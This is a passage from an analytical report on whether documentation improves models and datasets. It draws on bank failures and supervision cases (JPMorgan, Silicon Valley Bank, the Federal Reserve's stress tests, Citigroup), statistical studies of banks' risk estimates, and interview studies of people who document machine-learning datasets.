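| 3.5 years | $8.0 billion | $6.3 billion | 17% |
| None, because depositors leave at once | $8.0 billion | $0 | 80% |

If the bank's limit is a fall of 30%, the bank can end a breach by moving from the first row to the second. This is self-deception rather than good risk management unless the bank has good evidence that depositors will stay.

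Silicon Valley Bank had documents supporting its new assumption, including a consultant's deposit study and its own analysis, but Barr's team considered the support poor. The bank's deposits had grown so fast that it had little history to go on, and its customers were unusual. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which gives depositors a reason to move their money sooner. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

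A reader could have judged whether the outside expert's study applied in April 2022 if the bank's file had included how many years of deposits the study covered, whether rates had risen sharply in any of them, and how many of the depositors were young companies that spent more than they earned. A statement that the study supported the assumption could be true, but it would fit almost any bank.

In several annual examinations, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022, when they cited the bank's simulations, which they thought were unreliable. When the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the review, it admitted that supervisors who identified vulnerabilities "did not take sufficient steps" to get the bank to fix them.

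The new assumption probably did not cause the failure. The bank already owned the bonds by April 2022, and it had tolerated breaches under the old assumption for years. A better-supported deposit model would have continued to show a breach, but managers had been ignoring similar warnings. It might still have helped examiners, who would have found a continuing breach harder to ignore.

### The Federal Reserve's own models

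The Federal Reserve runs its own loss models for the stress tests. The 2011 guidance was advice to banks, but the head of the Federal Reserve's supervision division expected these models to meet it too. The people who documented and checked the models worked for one of the agencies that wrote the guidance, so any gaps in their work cannot be explained by unfamiliarity with it or by a bank's resentment of regulators.

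The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) examined how staff validated the stress test models. The investigators chose about 16% of the main models from the 2013–14 tests, favoring riskier ones. They read two validation reports on each and interviewed ten of the reviewers.

Nine of the ten described something that had limited their review, but only three had recorded any limitation in the report. Some specialists had trouble obtaining a model's documentation or understanding it, though it should have been clear even to an outsider. One team had to wait for access to the data. Another skipped a vendor model that it trusted because the model was widely used, and did not record that either. A manager reading these reports could easily have believed that the models had been checked more fully than they had.

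The Federal Reserve OIG attributed the omissions to the report template, which generally had a section for limits on implementing a model but none for limits on the review. The Federal Reserve added one, with examples such as lack of time or access to data. This modestly supports using templates, since these reviewers knew about the problems and described them when asked. But the template already had a section on vendor models, and the team that skipped a vendor model still didn't give its reasons.

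For the 2014–15 tests, the Federal Reserve recruited about 85 reviewers from across its system, who did the work alongside their ordinary jobs. They had only two months for the initial review and another three weeks to check developers' responses to critical findings. Developers could still change the models after the reviewers returned to their own departments.

Several reviewers had been unable to check such late changes before the models went into use, and some had not known about them. Developers had to describe each change in detail to the managers who oversaw development, but the validation unit received the log only after the models were running. This delay is a clear example of the integration problem. The validation unit had found a significantly higher risk of error in models that changed substantially after review.

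Incentives were also weak, despite the guidance's advice on evaluating validators. The Federal Reserve's validation unit rated its reviewers but did not formally share the ratings with them or their regular managers. It sent them a standard letter of thanks. One reviewer whose rating called for feedback got no formal feedback and validated models again the following year.

In August 2013 the Federal Reserve had criticised banks for incomplete model inventories. The inventory of its own stress-test models did not clearly state what each model was for, when it was last updated, whether it was working properly or when validators had examined it. Staff had filled in the inputs and outputs for only some models. The group that oversaw development and the validation unit gave investigators different accounts of which of them had been responsible for the inventory.

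The Federal Reserve already knew much of this, because its validation unit had completed three reviews of its own in 2014. In one, the unit noted that similar findings at banks had typically led to matters requiring attention or matters requiring immediate attention. In another, it compared itself with the industry and found that large banks generally employed full-time validators who worked all year. That comparison is some of the better evidence that validation at large banks was more than paperwork by 2014, because the reviewers were admitting that their own arrangements were worse.

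The unit already had approval for a permanent validation staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The investigators thought this would help but warned that a smaller group of permanent reviewers might grow too used to the same models. Six of the ten reviewers had stressed the need for fresh scrutiny.

The inspector general's report shows that an organisation can write a sound documentation standard and then fail to meet it for ordinary reasons, such as part-time staff and a log that arrives late. The report cannot show how much harm the gaps did, because the inspector general's staff did not test whether any model gave wrong answers.

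In 2016 the GAO considered the Federal Reserve's stress test models as a system. One model's output may feed another calculation, so errors can build up even if every model passes its own review. The guidance told banks to manage this combined risk, but the GAO found that the Federal Reserve had concentrated on individual models. According to FindKnowDo's *GAO Recommends Improving the Effectiveness of Federal Reserve System Stress Tests*, the GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve apply its development principles to the whole system. The GAO also wanted documentation of how the models interact, which even good documentation of each model might not include.

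The Federal Reserve "generally agreed" with the GAO's 15 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *US Government Accountability Office Reports on Limitations in Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank that wanted more transparency, wrote in May 2019 that many were still open.

Outsiders could do little to check the models. American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* reports that Jeb Hensarling, the Republican committee chairman who had requested the GAO report, said secrecy made it almost impossible to measure the integrity of the results. The following year, the Federal Reserve proposed in its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* to describe its principles for developing and validating the models, and said it held its models to the same standards as banks' models. The inspector general's report is a reason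 to treat that claim as an aim rather than a description of the Fed's practice.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve went much further and proposed to publish the models' documentation and take public comments on it. Banks would have the expertise to find mistakes and a strong motive to report those that raise their required capital, but they would lose by reporting mistakes that lower it. They could also use the published formulas to choose assets that look safer in the test than they are. Academics might catch some of the errors that banks would rather leave in place, although they wouldn't be paid to look for them.

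### Citigroup's six years of repairs

In October 2020 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued consent orders against Citigroup over its data governance, risk management and internal controls, and the bank paid a $400 million fine. That summer it had mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*, but the orders were about systems across the whole bank.

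The OCC found that the deficiencies amounted to unsafe or unsound practices and contributed to violations of law or regulation, according to regreport.info's *Comptroller terminates six enforcement actions, including one against Citibank* (2025).

Citigroup agreed to a comprehensive plan for repairing its data, but Banking Exchange's *Citibank fined 136 million over unresolved data issues* reports that a 2023 Federal Reserve examination found inadequate progress. In July 2024 the Federal Reserve and the OCC imposed almost $136 million in new fines, and the OCC amended its order. Jane Fraser, the chief executive, acknowledged that the bank had not moved quickly enough in some areas, including data. Her admission is credible because it was against the bank's interest, although the regulators' actions had by then made the problem hard to deny.

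The OCC removed the amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 orders in place. Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025) took the removal as a sign that the bank was closer to finishing. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Reduces Regulatory Mandate Covering Citi’s Risk Management Systems*, the OCC's stated reason was that it believed the bank's safety and soundness and its compliance with the law did not require "the continued existence of the amendment". That falls short of a finding that the data were now reliable.

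Citigroup said at the time that most of its programmes were "at or nearly at target state". PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the bank was preparing an internal audit, which it hoped to give regulators by the first quarter of 2027. In December the regulators told the bank they would keep the consent orders until it made more progress, according to PYMNTS's *US Regulators Keep Citi Under Consent Orders Due to Data Reporting Issues* (2026).

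Citigroup and its regulators may both be right, because most of the bank's programmes could be nearly finished while those for data are not. A programme might also reach its target by delivering new policies, systems and data dictionaries while the reports that depend on them still contain errors. The Basel Committee had seen something similar at banks that declared themselves compliant, but the public record does not show whether Citigroup has the same problem.

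The case weakens the idea that penalties and money would quickly fix poor data records. Citigroup was under legally binding orders, had been fined more than $500 million and had a chief executive who publicly accepted the problem, yet it had not fixed the problem after six years. It may still have spent too little on the people who know the data. But slow progress under that much pressure also fits the integration explanation, in which each repair depends on changing systems the bank uses every day.

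### Missing records and overruled ones

The first three cases come out differently on the five tests.

| Test | JPMorgan's VaR model | Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption | Federal Reserve's stress-test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to its object? | Yes; reviewers identified the manual spreadsheets | In part; the study had little relevant history behind it | In part; most reviewers left out limits on their work |
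| Could an outsider reconstruct the work? | Perhaps, but apparently nobody did so in time to catch the error | Unknown | Doubtful for some models; reviewers struggled with the documents |
| Current? | No; nobody followed up the planned automation | Doubtful; rates were rising fast | No; late changes escaped review and the inventory had gaps |
| Read by someone else? | Yes, by the reviewers | Probably, by managers and examiners | Yes, by reviewers, but sometimes too late |
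| Changed a decision? | Not enough to stop approval | Yes, but for the worse | Yes; developers had to answer critical findings before using a model |

The public record on Citigroup does not describe individual datasets, which the tests of specificity, reconstruction and readership require. Regulators complained of persistent weaknesses, which suggests that at least some records were out of date or unreliable. Their findings changed what the bank worked on, but this is evidence more about enforcement than about any document.

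JPMorgan is the clearest case of people overruling a documented warning. The warning in the review file was specific and correct, and a longer file would have given the reviewers more to read before the same deadline. The bank needed someone with the authority to hold back the model until the automation was finished. Silicon Valley Bank is a mixed case. Its managers did not act on the repeated breaches in front of them, then relied on a study that documented the wrong things. Requiring specific evidence might have exposed the study's weakness, but the managers could still have ignored the result.

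Information was missing or unreliable at the Federal Reserve and Citigroup. A rule that requires better records can help most in cases like these, and the section the Federal Reserve added to its template is a small example. Even there, the late changes needed a different timetable, because the reviewers had gone back to their regular jobs and would not have read a better description.

The Silicon Valley Bank case also shows a weakness in the fifth test. A document that changes a decision is more than a compliance artifact, but it can do more harm than one if people believe something false because of it. The deposit study did influence decisions. A useful record must also contain enough information for readers to check its conclusion and reject it if it is wrong.

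The task force later used JPMorgan's ignored notes to help establish that the reviewers had known about the spreadsheets before they approved the model. Even when a file fails to inform a decision, it can help show who was responsible for that decision, which gives examiners a legitimate reason to want one. This may also make some people reluctant to write things down.

### Who gets an inquiry

Investigators study failures, so model reviews that prevent a failure go unreported. Suppose reviewers at large banks object to 200 models in a year and the banks repair 195 of them. If one of the other five causes a huge loss, the public reads about the one objection that a bank ignored and not about the 195 repairs. Anyone who judged model reviews from that report alone would conclude that they never work.

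The same filter affects what outsiders can see of supervision. Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* notes that the Federal Reserve released a large amount of confidential material about Silicon Valley Bank with its 2023 review. The Federal Reserve does not release such material when a bank corrects its deposit model after an examiner's question and stays in business.

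Model reviewers write many caveats, most of which never matter. After a loss, investigators know which caveat to look for, and in hindsight it looks like a warning that any competent manager would have heeded. JPMorgan's reviewers were right about the spreadsheets, but the reports on the loss do not include how many of the bank's other models ran on equally clumsy spreadsheets without causing trouble.

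The inspector general's work on stress-test models is less affected by this, because no disaster prompted it. The investigators favoured risky models and those with more serious findings, so the sample probably looked worse than average, although the models were also more prominent than most and had more people overseeing them. Of the four cases, this is still the closest to an ordinary inspection of ordinary work, and the investigators found missing limitations, unreviewed changes and an incomplete inventory. Such gaps may therefore be common where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

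*Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* (Campbell, 2026) reported that public citations by federal bank regulators had fallen steadily for a decade under both parties. Banks may have improved, or regulators may have handled more problems privately or let more of them go, and the number of public citations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

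## Statistical studies of supervision and model accuracy

Economists have compared banks' estimates with later defaults and losses, or with other banks' estimates for the same borrower. These comparisons come closer to showing whether models that banks document and supervisors review are usually right, which inquiries into failures cannot show. Most of the economists' evidence concerns models that help determine how much capital a bank needs, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank with an approved model needs less capital when the model produces a lower probability of default, so the bank gains from a low estimate even if it is wrong.

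Binding rules require banks to validate these models, and supervisors must approve them. If documentation and review were enough to make models accurate, these should be among banks' most accurate.

A model can be accurate in how it ranks borrowers or in the level of risk it predicts. It ranks them well if those it rates as riskier default more often. It gets the level right if, for example, about 2% of the borrowers it gives a 2% chance of default do default. A model that predicts default rates of 0.5% and 2% for two groups whose true rates are 1% and 4% ranks the groups correctly but understates the risk of each by half.

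### Approved models in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies how German banks adopted Basel II from 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones applied to use their own models. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and after approval it had to validate the model annually. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so from 2008 to 2012 a bank's estimates could determine capital for some of its loans but not yet for others, whose models were awaiting approval.

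The approved models underestimated the default rate in every year. Their average estimate was 1.8%, while the actual yearly rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans awaiting approval, the average estimate was 2.6%, and the actual yearly rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%.

Differences between borrowers might explain this, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had loans of both types in the same year, from different banks. Every bank was estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, but the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than the others.

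The proportional error was largest among the loans that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of all loans under approved models by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest quarter accounted for €24.4 billion of that increase. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, which suggests they knew about the risk.

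The approved models were nevertheless better at ranking borrowers. This can't be attributed to supervisory review, because banks started with their best-performing models and supervisors held back the weaker ones. But the better ranking does make poor modelling a less likely explanation for the optimism.

Banks do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, since a loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan came under an approved model. The error was concentrated in newer loans. By 2009, estimates were too low for loans made in the year after the reform, by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's management. A file could explain exactly how the model uses management quality without showing that someone had scored it generously.

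New loans could also have low risk estimates without any bank trying to save capital, because a firm looking for a loan may end up with whichever bank's model gives it the lowest estimate. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out, although they thought the higher interest rates suggested that the banks knew these loans were riskier than estimated.

### The same borrower at different banks

The closest American evidence comes from Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. They compared the estimates of 15 large American and foreign banks for syndicated loans, which several banks share. The data cover 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median. Typically only two of the 15 banks reported on a given loan, so the median was often the midpoint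 between two estimates.

One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a reported default probability 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. For a typical loan, a gap of that size could change risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by about a third.

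Most of these data come from after April 2011, when the American banks in the sample were already subject to the 2011 guidance. The guidance evidently did not make large banks' estimates agree. Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it is unclear whether the bank 69% above the median was the inaccurate one.

The pattern also appeared within individual banks as their capital changed. Lasting differences in caution, which could lead some banks to hold more capital and report higher risk without any manipulation, would not explain this. Low-capital banks' risk estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, perhaps because they priced loans using information that they left out of the reported estimates. This result is weaker because only eight banks had enough loans for the test. Plosser and Santos (2018) reached the same main conclusions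 in the journal version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*.

In Germany, Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe borrowers, while in the United States, Plosser and Santos found the strongest link between low capital and low estimates for risky ones. Each team took its result as a sign that banks were saving capital. A small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital on safe borrowers, but a bank has to cut further to save as much on risky ones. Because capital saving could explain both results, it is hard to disprove with either. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since Plosser and Santos measured gaps in percentage points, which tend to be larger where the probability is higher.

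### Trading losses above the forecast

Trading models are easier to test, because a bank learns the next day whether its loss exceeded its value at risk (VaR). At the 99% level, an accurate model should produce on average 0.63 of these "exceptions" in a quarter of 63 trading days (63 × 0.01).

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian institutions.

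| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |

The low figure for 2010–2013 is more likely due to calmer markets than to the 2011 guidance, since the figure was even lower before the crisis, when markets were also calmer.

Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time, controlling for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, a fairly typical change, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. An accurate model should produce the same number of exceptions regardless of how much equity the bank has.

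The Basel rules provided a second test, because a bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and can face a higher capital charge. Banks just over that threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank already over the threshold has less to lose by underreporting. They doubt that persistently failing models explain the gap, because model quality is unlikely to change sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth. The link between low equity and later exceptions also remained when they controlled for earlier exceptions.

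Banks can lower their estimates of trading risk without hiding how they made them. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A competent developer would normally record all three choices in the model's file.

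### Two complete files for one portfolio

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans and expects to lose 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults. Its expected loss for the year depends on the default probability:

$1 billion × 1.0% × 45% = $4.5 million

$1 billion × 0.8% × 45% = $3.6 million

The bank could arrive at either figure honestly. For example, it might have twelve years of data with the same number of loans in each. In the first four years, which include a recession, 1.4% of borrowers defaulted per year. In the last eight, 0.8% did. Using all twelve years gives an average of 1.0%, and using only the last eight gives 0.8%.

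A developer who prefers 1.0% can write that the data should cover a full economic cycle, while one who prefers 0.8% can write that the bank has tightened its lending standards since the recession, so the older loans are no longer representative. Either file could list every source, definition and exclusion, allowing someone else to reproduce the number exactly. The files would not show whether the second developer chose the eight years before or after seeing which period gave the lower number.

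Later defaults may not show which estimate is right either. If the portfolio consists of 1,000 loans of $1 million each, the two estimates imply 8 and 10 defaults a year, but even if borrowers default independently, chance commonly moves the total by about three in either direction. With 10,000 loans of $100,000 each, the estimates imply 80 and 100 defaults and chance typically moves the total by only about ten, so one year's results would be more informative. Supervisors face a version of this problem because, as Behn and colleagues point out, they assess models one at a time and have fewer loans to examine than the economists did.

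Documentation would help more if the file had to include the rejected figure. A reader could then see that leaving out four years reduces the expected loss by $900,000, and could ask for evidence that lending standards really changed. In the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called for comparison with alternative approaches and warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Someone who does not benefit from the lower figure therefore has to read the file, and the bank has to take that person's objections seriously.

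### Closer supervision and safer banks

There is better evidence that supervision as a whole makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) relies on the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts. Examiners spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank of a given size therefore gets more attention if the other banks in its district are smaller.

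Hirtle and colleagues matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that were largest in their districts received more attention from supervisors and had shares of non-performing loans that were 15% to 25% lower. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. Profits were no lower, and growth was not significantly slower.

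These comparisons are valid only if being large for one's district does not itself make a bank safer. A dominant local bank might be able to choose safer borrowers, for example, and Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out such effects. They also could not tell which supervisory activities mattered. They mention that requests for information may lead banks to invest in better data systems, which would be similar to a benefit of documentation. But a bank can also become safer by making fewer risky loans, without its models becoming more accurate.

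Hirtle and Kovner (2020) also concluded in *Bank Supervision*, a literature review, that closer supervision reduces risk with little effect on profits, though studies disagree about whether it reduces lending. They describe work by Berger and Davies (1998), who found that examinations affected the values banks reported for their loans and produced new information about the banks' condition. This finding is more relevant to documentation than the fall in risk because it suggests that inspection can change the figures banks report.

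Who supervises a bank also seems to matter. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that after the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of some banks, those banks had to hold more capital for loans to the same firms than banks that stayed under national supervisors. They also found that national supervisors had favoured larger institutions. Some of the extra capital may therefore reflect a stricter supervisor rather than better documentation.

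Beyer and Kund's more recent *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models* examines 267 European inspections from 2014 to 2020. After each inspection, supervisors imposed a capital add-on, which made the bank calculate its capital as if its loans were riskier until it fixed the model. For 50 banks, the paper compares the size of these add-ons with the number of open findings at each of four levels of severity. Only the number of findings at the highest level predicted the size.

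Breaches of the rules on handling data were also associated with larger add-ons. Banks with at least one open breach had add-ons that were larger by about 0.6% of total assets, while the average add-on was about 1%. The effect was not statistically significant in one of the checks. Inspectors gave 8.4% of data findings the highest severity, compared with 5.7% of other findings.

This supports the view that poor data damage models more than many small faults do. The evidence is partly circular, though, because supervisors decide both the severity of a finding and the size of the add-on. Beyer and Kund did not separate badly documented data from data that were wrong or incomplete.

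### Why the effect of documentation stays hidden

None of the four main studies measured what the model files contained. The factors that varied in their comparisons make it impossible to work out the effect of documentation afterwards.

| Study | Comparison | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Behn and colleagues | Approved and pending models | Approval, later review and the reward for a low estimate |
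| Plosser and Santos | Banks lending to the same borrower | Capital and other characteristics of the banks |
| Begley and colleagues | The same bank at different times | Mainly equity capital |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Similar banks in different districts | The total amount of supervisory attention |

In Germany, approved models had been through more review and were also more optimistic, but this does not show that review made them worse, because approval also made low estimates profitable. Models still awaiting approval probably had substantial documentation too, since the bank had to persuade a supervisor to accept them. The study therefore tests the effect of the profit incentive more than the effect of documentation.

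In the other two studies of reported risk, much the same documentation rules applied to banks with plenty of capital and banks with very little. This shows that the rules did not remove the bias, but it is unknown whether they reduced it, because there was no comparable group of banks without such rules. In the study of supervisory hours, any improvement in files would have come with more meetings, checks and pressure from examiners, so its effect cannot be separated from theirs.

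### Two thresholds that could provide a test

A better test would compare banks that came under a documentation standard with similar banks that did not. One opportunity came in 2017, when the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The FDIC added a footnote saying it did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

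A researcher could use a method called difference-in-differences to compare FDIC-supervised banks just above and just below $1 billion, before and after 2017. Suppose the average error in forecasts of loan losses fell from 30% to 22% at the larger banks and from 32% to 27% at the smaller ones. The larger banks improved by eight percentage points and the smaller ones by five. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the guidance accounts for the three-point difference.

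The researcher would need two kinds of data. The first is predicted and actual losses for the same loans, which are mostly in confidential files. Public accounts offer only a rough substitute, which is to compare the amount a bank sets aside for bad loans with what it later writes off. The second is a measure of documentation, such as how many outside statisticians could refit a sample of the bank's models from the documentation alone. Without this measure, the researcher could not tell whether an improvement came from better documentation or from the guidance's advice on validation or governance, which arrived at the same time.

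Several things could spoil the comparison:

- Many FDIC-supervised banks belong to holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervises, so their groups had been under the guidance since 2011.
- The text had been public for six years, and other FDIC-supervised banks may have adopted parts of it voluntarily.
- The exception for complex users means that some banks below the line were covered, probably including those with the most to document.
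- Banks of this size often buy their models, and may have too few defaults for a clear result.
- The pandemic and new accounting rules for expected loan losses, which US banks adopted between 2020 and 2023, changed how much banks set aside. If they affected banks on the two sides of the line differently, the comparison would be misleading.

The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks above a $30 billion threshold. A researcher could use that threshold to test the effect of removing a standard, by following models built after April 2026 and checking whether forecasts became less accurate, or errors took longer to find, at banks below it. It would be important to keep following the models after their developers had left, when poor documentation should do the most harm.

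This test has a more basic weakness. For banks of every size, the agencies dropped the standard that an outsider should be able to understand a model. The $30 billion line therefore separates banks under a much weaker text from banks that may have no relevant guidance, and a finding of no difference would be little evidence about the 2011 standard. Few US banks are near the line, and smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk may still find the guidance relevant. The agencies also raised the threshold for matters requiring attention (MRAs) in the same year. Banks have reason to keep their old templates, and if they do, their files may hardly change for years.

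A single large bank could run a cleaner test by choosing half of its new models at random, giving their developers extra time to document them for an outsider, and leaving the rest under its usual policy. Validators who did not know the purpose of the trial could then review all the models, and the bank could count the substantive errors they found and the models it changed as a result. It could also compare forecasts with outcomes a few years later. Random assignment would deal with most of the confounding that affects the two thresholds. However, the result would apply only to that bank, and developers might write more carefully simply because they knew somebody would read the file.

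## Interviews and experiments with people who document datasets

People who build machine-learning datasets give researchers fairly consistent reasons for documenting them badly. They say the work takes time, employers rarely reward it, and it is done separately from the code and data they use all day. Interviews and experiments can show how a document became thin or out of date, which economists could not learn by comparing banks' estimates with later losses. But most of this research involves small groups, many of them at large technology companies, and it more often records what people said they needed than what they did.

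### Fifty-one tools with little testing

Researchers have proposed many templates for documenting datasets, so a shortage of them is not the problem. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, found through a search in early 2025. Fifty-one proposed tools, ranging from lists of questions such as datasheets to software, and the other eight studied tools in use. Thirty-one of the proposed tools appeared between 2022 and 2024.

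The designers of these tools disagree about what documentation is for. Some want to make a dataset's creators think about their choices. Others want to help users judge quickly whether the data suit their purpose, or to tidy up collections where nobody can tell which version of a file is current. These aims can conflict. Asking who a dataset might harm may make its creator think for an hour, but the answer slows down a reader who only wants to know the licence.

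According to Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, most designers offered little evidence that their tools achieved any of these aims. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving users or other affected people in the design, and only two described both asking for their views and using those views in the tool. Some designers may have consulted people without mentioning it, and companies may have better private tools.

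An earlier review, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), covered 37 documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. It also found that people lacked incentives and resources, and that the frameworks fitted poorly into their existing work. The two reviews probably draw on many of the same interviews, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Hours and credit

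*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of people writing dataset documentation. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 14 people at one large international technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and researchers. They then sent the participants all 51 datasheet questions in a 15-page Word document, asked them to answer for a dataset they had worked with recently, and interviewed them again about the experience. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped devise the datasheet, so they had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

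Of the 11 completed datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. The person who wrote it spent five to six hours, mostly on a task the researchers had added, noting where the team already recorded the information. Others took between half an hour and three hours. Many answered only the first part of a question. People who did not know an answer often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked anybody for help. Five wrote, in effect, that their dataset was suitable for any task. That answer would be false for the invented loan file, which is unsuitable for small businesses.

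The exercise was artificial. It was not part of anyone's job, and datasheets were designed for teams to adapt the questions and answer them at different stages of their work. Heger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the exercise as a test of datasheets. But many people write real documentation under similar conditions, with no requirement to do it and no time set aside.

The number of hours needed looks manageable. A team that made 100 datasets a year and spent three hours documenting each would need 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of one person's time. Better documents would take longer. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite an estimate of six to 24 hours just to create a template for a FactSheet, a format for describing AI services.

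Lack of credit may be the bigger obstacle. One participant told Heger and colleagues, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) reports similar complaints from a more varied group of 24 people. Twelve worked at companies that provide AI platforms, eight at big technology companies and four at consultancies. All of them already worked on documentation, so they probably took it more seriously than most of their colleagues. Chang and Custis worked for the Partnership on AI, an organisation that promotes shared documentation standards.

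Some engineers told Chang and Custis that documentation did not affect their performance reviews or promotions. A start-up founder called documentation a "luxury", and a chief technology officer said that the company's board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager. Some clients explicitly asked the consultancies not to prioritize documentation. A person who led documentation at a large company said that writers get very little from it because they already know the information. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had made the same observation about bank models in 2011.

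The problem extends beyond documentation to data work in general. Sambasivan and colleagues studied AI in high-stakes fields in "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" (2021). According to *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), they described "data cascades", in which undervalued data work leads to model failures later. The blank payment histories in the loan file are a small example.

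Many academic researchers also feel that they get too little credit for sharing data. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey with 6,091 responses in which 60% felt this way and almost three-quarters had never received support with publishing their data. In another survey it cites, 46% of respondents named organising the data as an obstacle to sharing, while 26% named lack of time. Sharing data involves more than documenting it, but the second survey suggests that paying for extra hours would not be enough, because some people need help from somebody who knows how to do the work.

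The harder datasheet questions call for knowledge that engineers often lack. One is how much the data collectors were paid, which an engineer may be able to learn only from contracts or personnel records. Others are about possible harm. *Advancing Data Equity* (2025) surveyed people who work on language data and found that only 23% had experience reducing bias in training data, while 32% had experience developing ways to evaluate the data's effectiveness. A focus group for the same study raised short contracts as a problem, and someone on a short contract has little reason to learn how to answer such questions well.

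### The people who know and the people who write

The person writing a datasheet often lacks information that people at other stages of the process have. At the company that Heger and colleagues studied, software engineers tended to work on data soon after collection, while data scientists tended to work on versions that others had already cleaned and combined. The data scientists often could not say how, when or from whom the company had obtained the data, and trusted that earlier teams had handled it properly. The engineers struggled with questions about cleaning and labelling. Each group wanted to know more about the part of the process it did not see, but hardly anyone asked about it.

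Similarly, a clerk who typed applicants' stated incomes into the bank's system in 2012 would have known that nobody checked them, but an analyst who documents the loan file years later can't tell that from the income column.

Annotators, who label the data that many models learn from, are even further from the finished document. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of data annotation for computer vision, Miceli and colleagues point out that practical knowledge about data often stays with experienced workers and may disappear when they leave. They also want researchers to examine the hierarchy around annotators, because an account of individual workers' behaviour can end up blaming them for decisions made above them. For example, a datasheet might report that annotators disagreed about 10% of images without mentioning that the client had insisted on categories that did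 not fit the images.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) relies less on what people say about their work. The researchers interviewed 43 data workers, ten at an outsourcing company in Argentina and 33 on three online platforms in Venezuela. They also observed workers dealing with clients, software and written task instructions. Those instructions are easy to attach to a datasheet and would show readers what the client asked for, but not how workers handled cases the instructions didn't cover.

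In 2026, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues still described data workers' labour as "invisible and undervalued" in *Reimagining Data Work*. They held workshops in which journalists and activists helped annotate news about gender-related violence in several languages, and they treated the annotators as experts. Such discussions can reveal disagreements worth recording, but they are slow, and these participants cared about the subject. A company that pays by the label would have to change how it buys annotation to do the same.

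These studies suggest that complete dataset documentation takes more than extra staff time. A data scientist given an afternoon to fill in a datasheet may write a longer document but leave the same blanks, because the people who know the missing facts never see the form.
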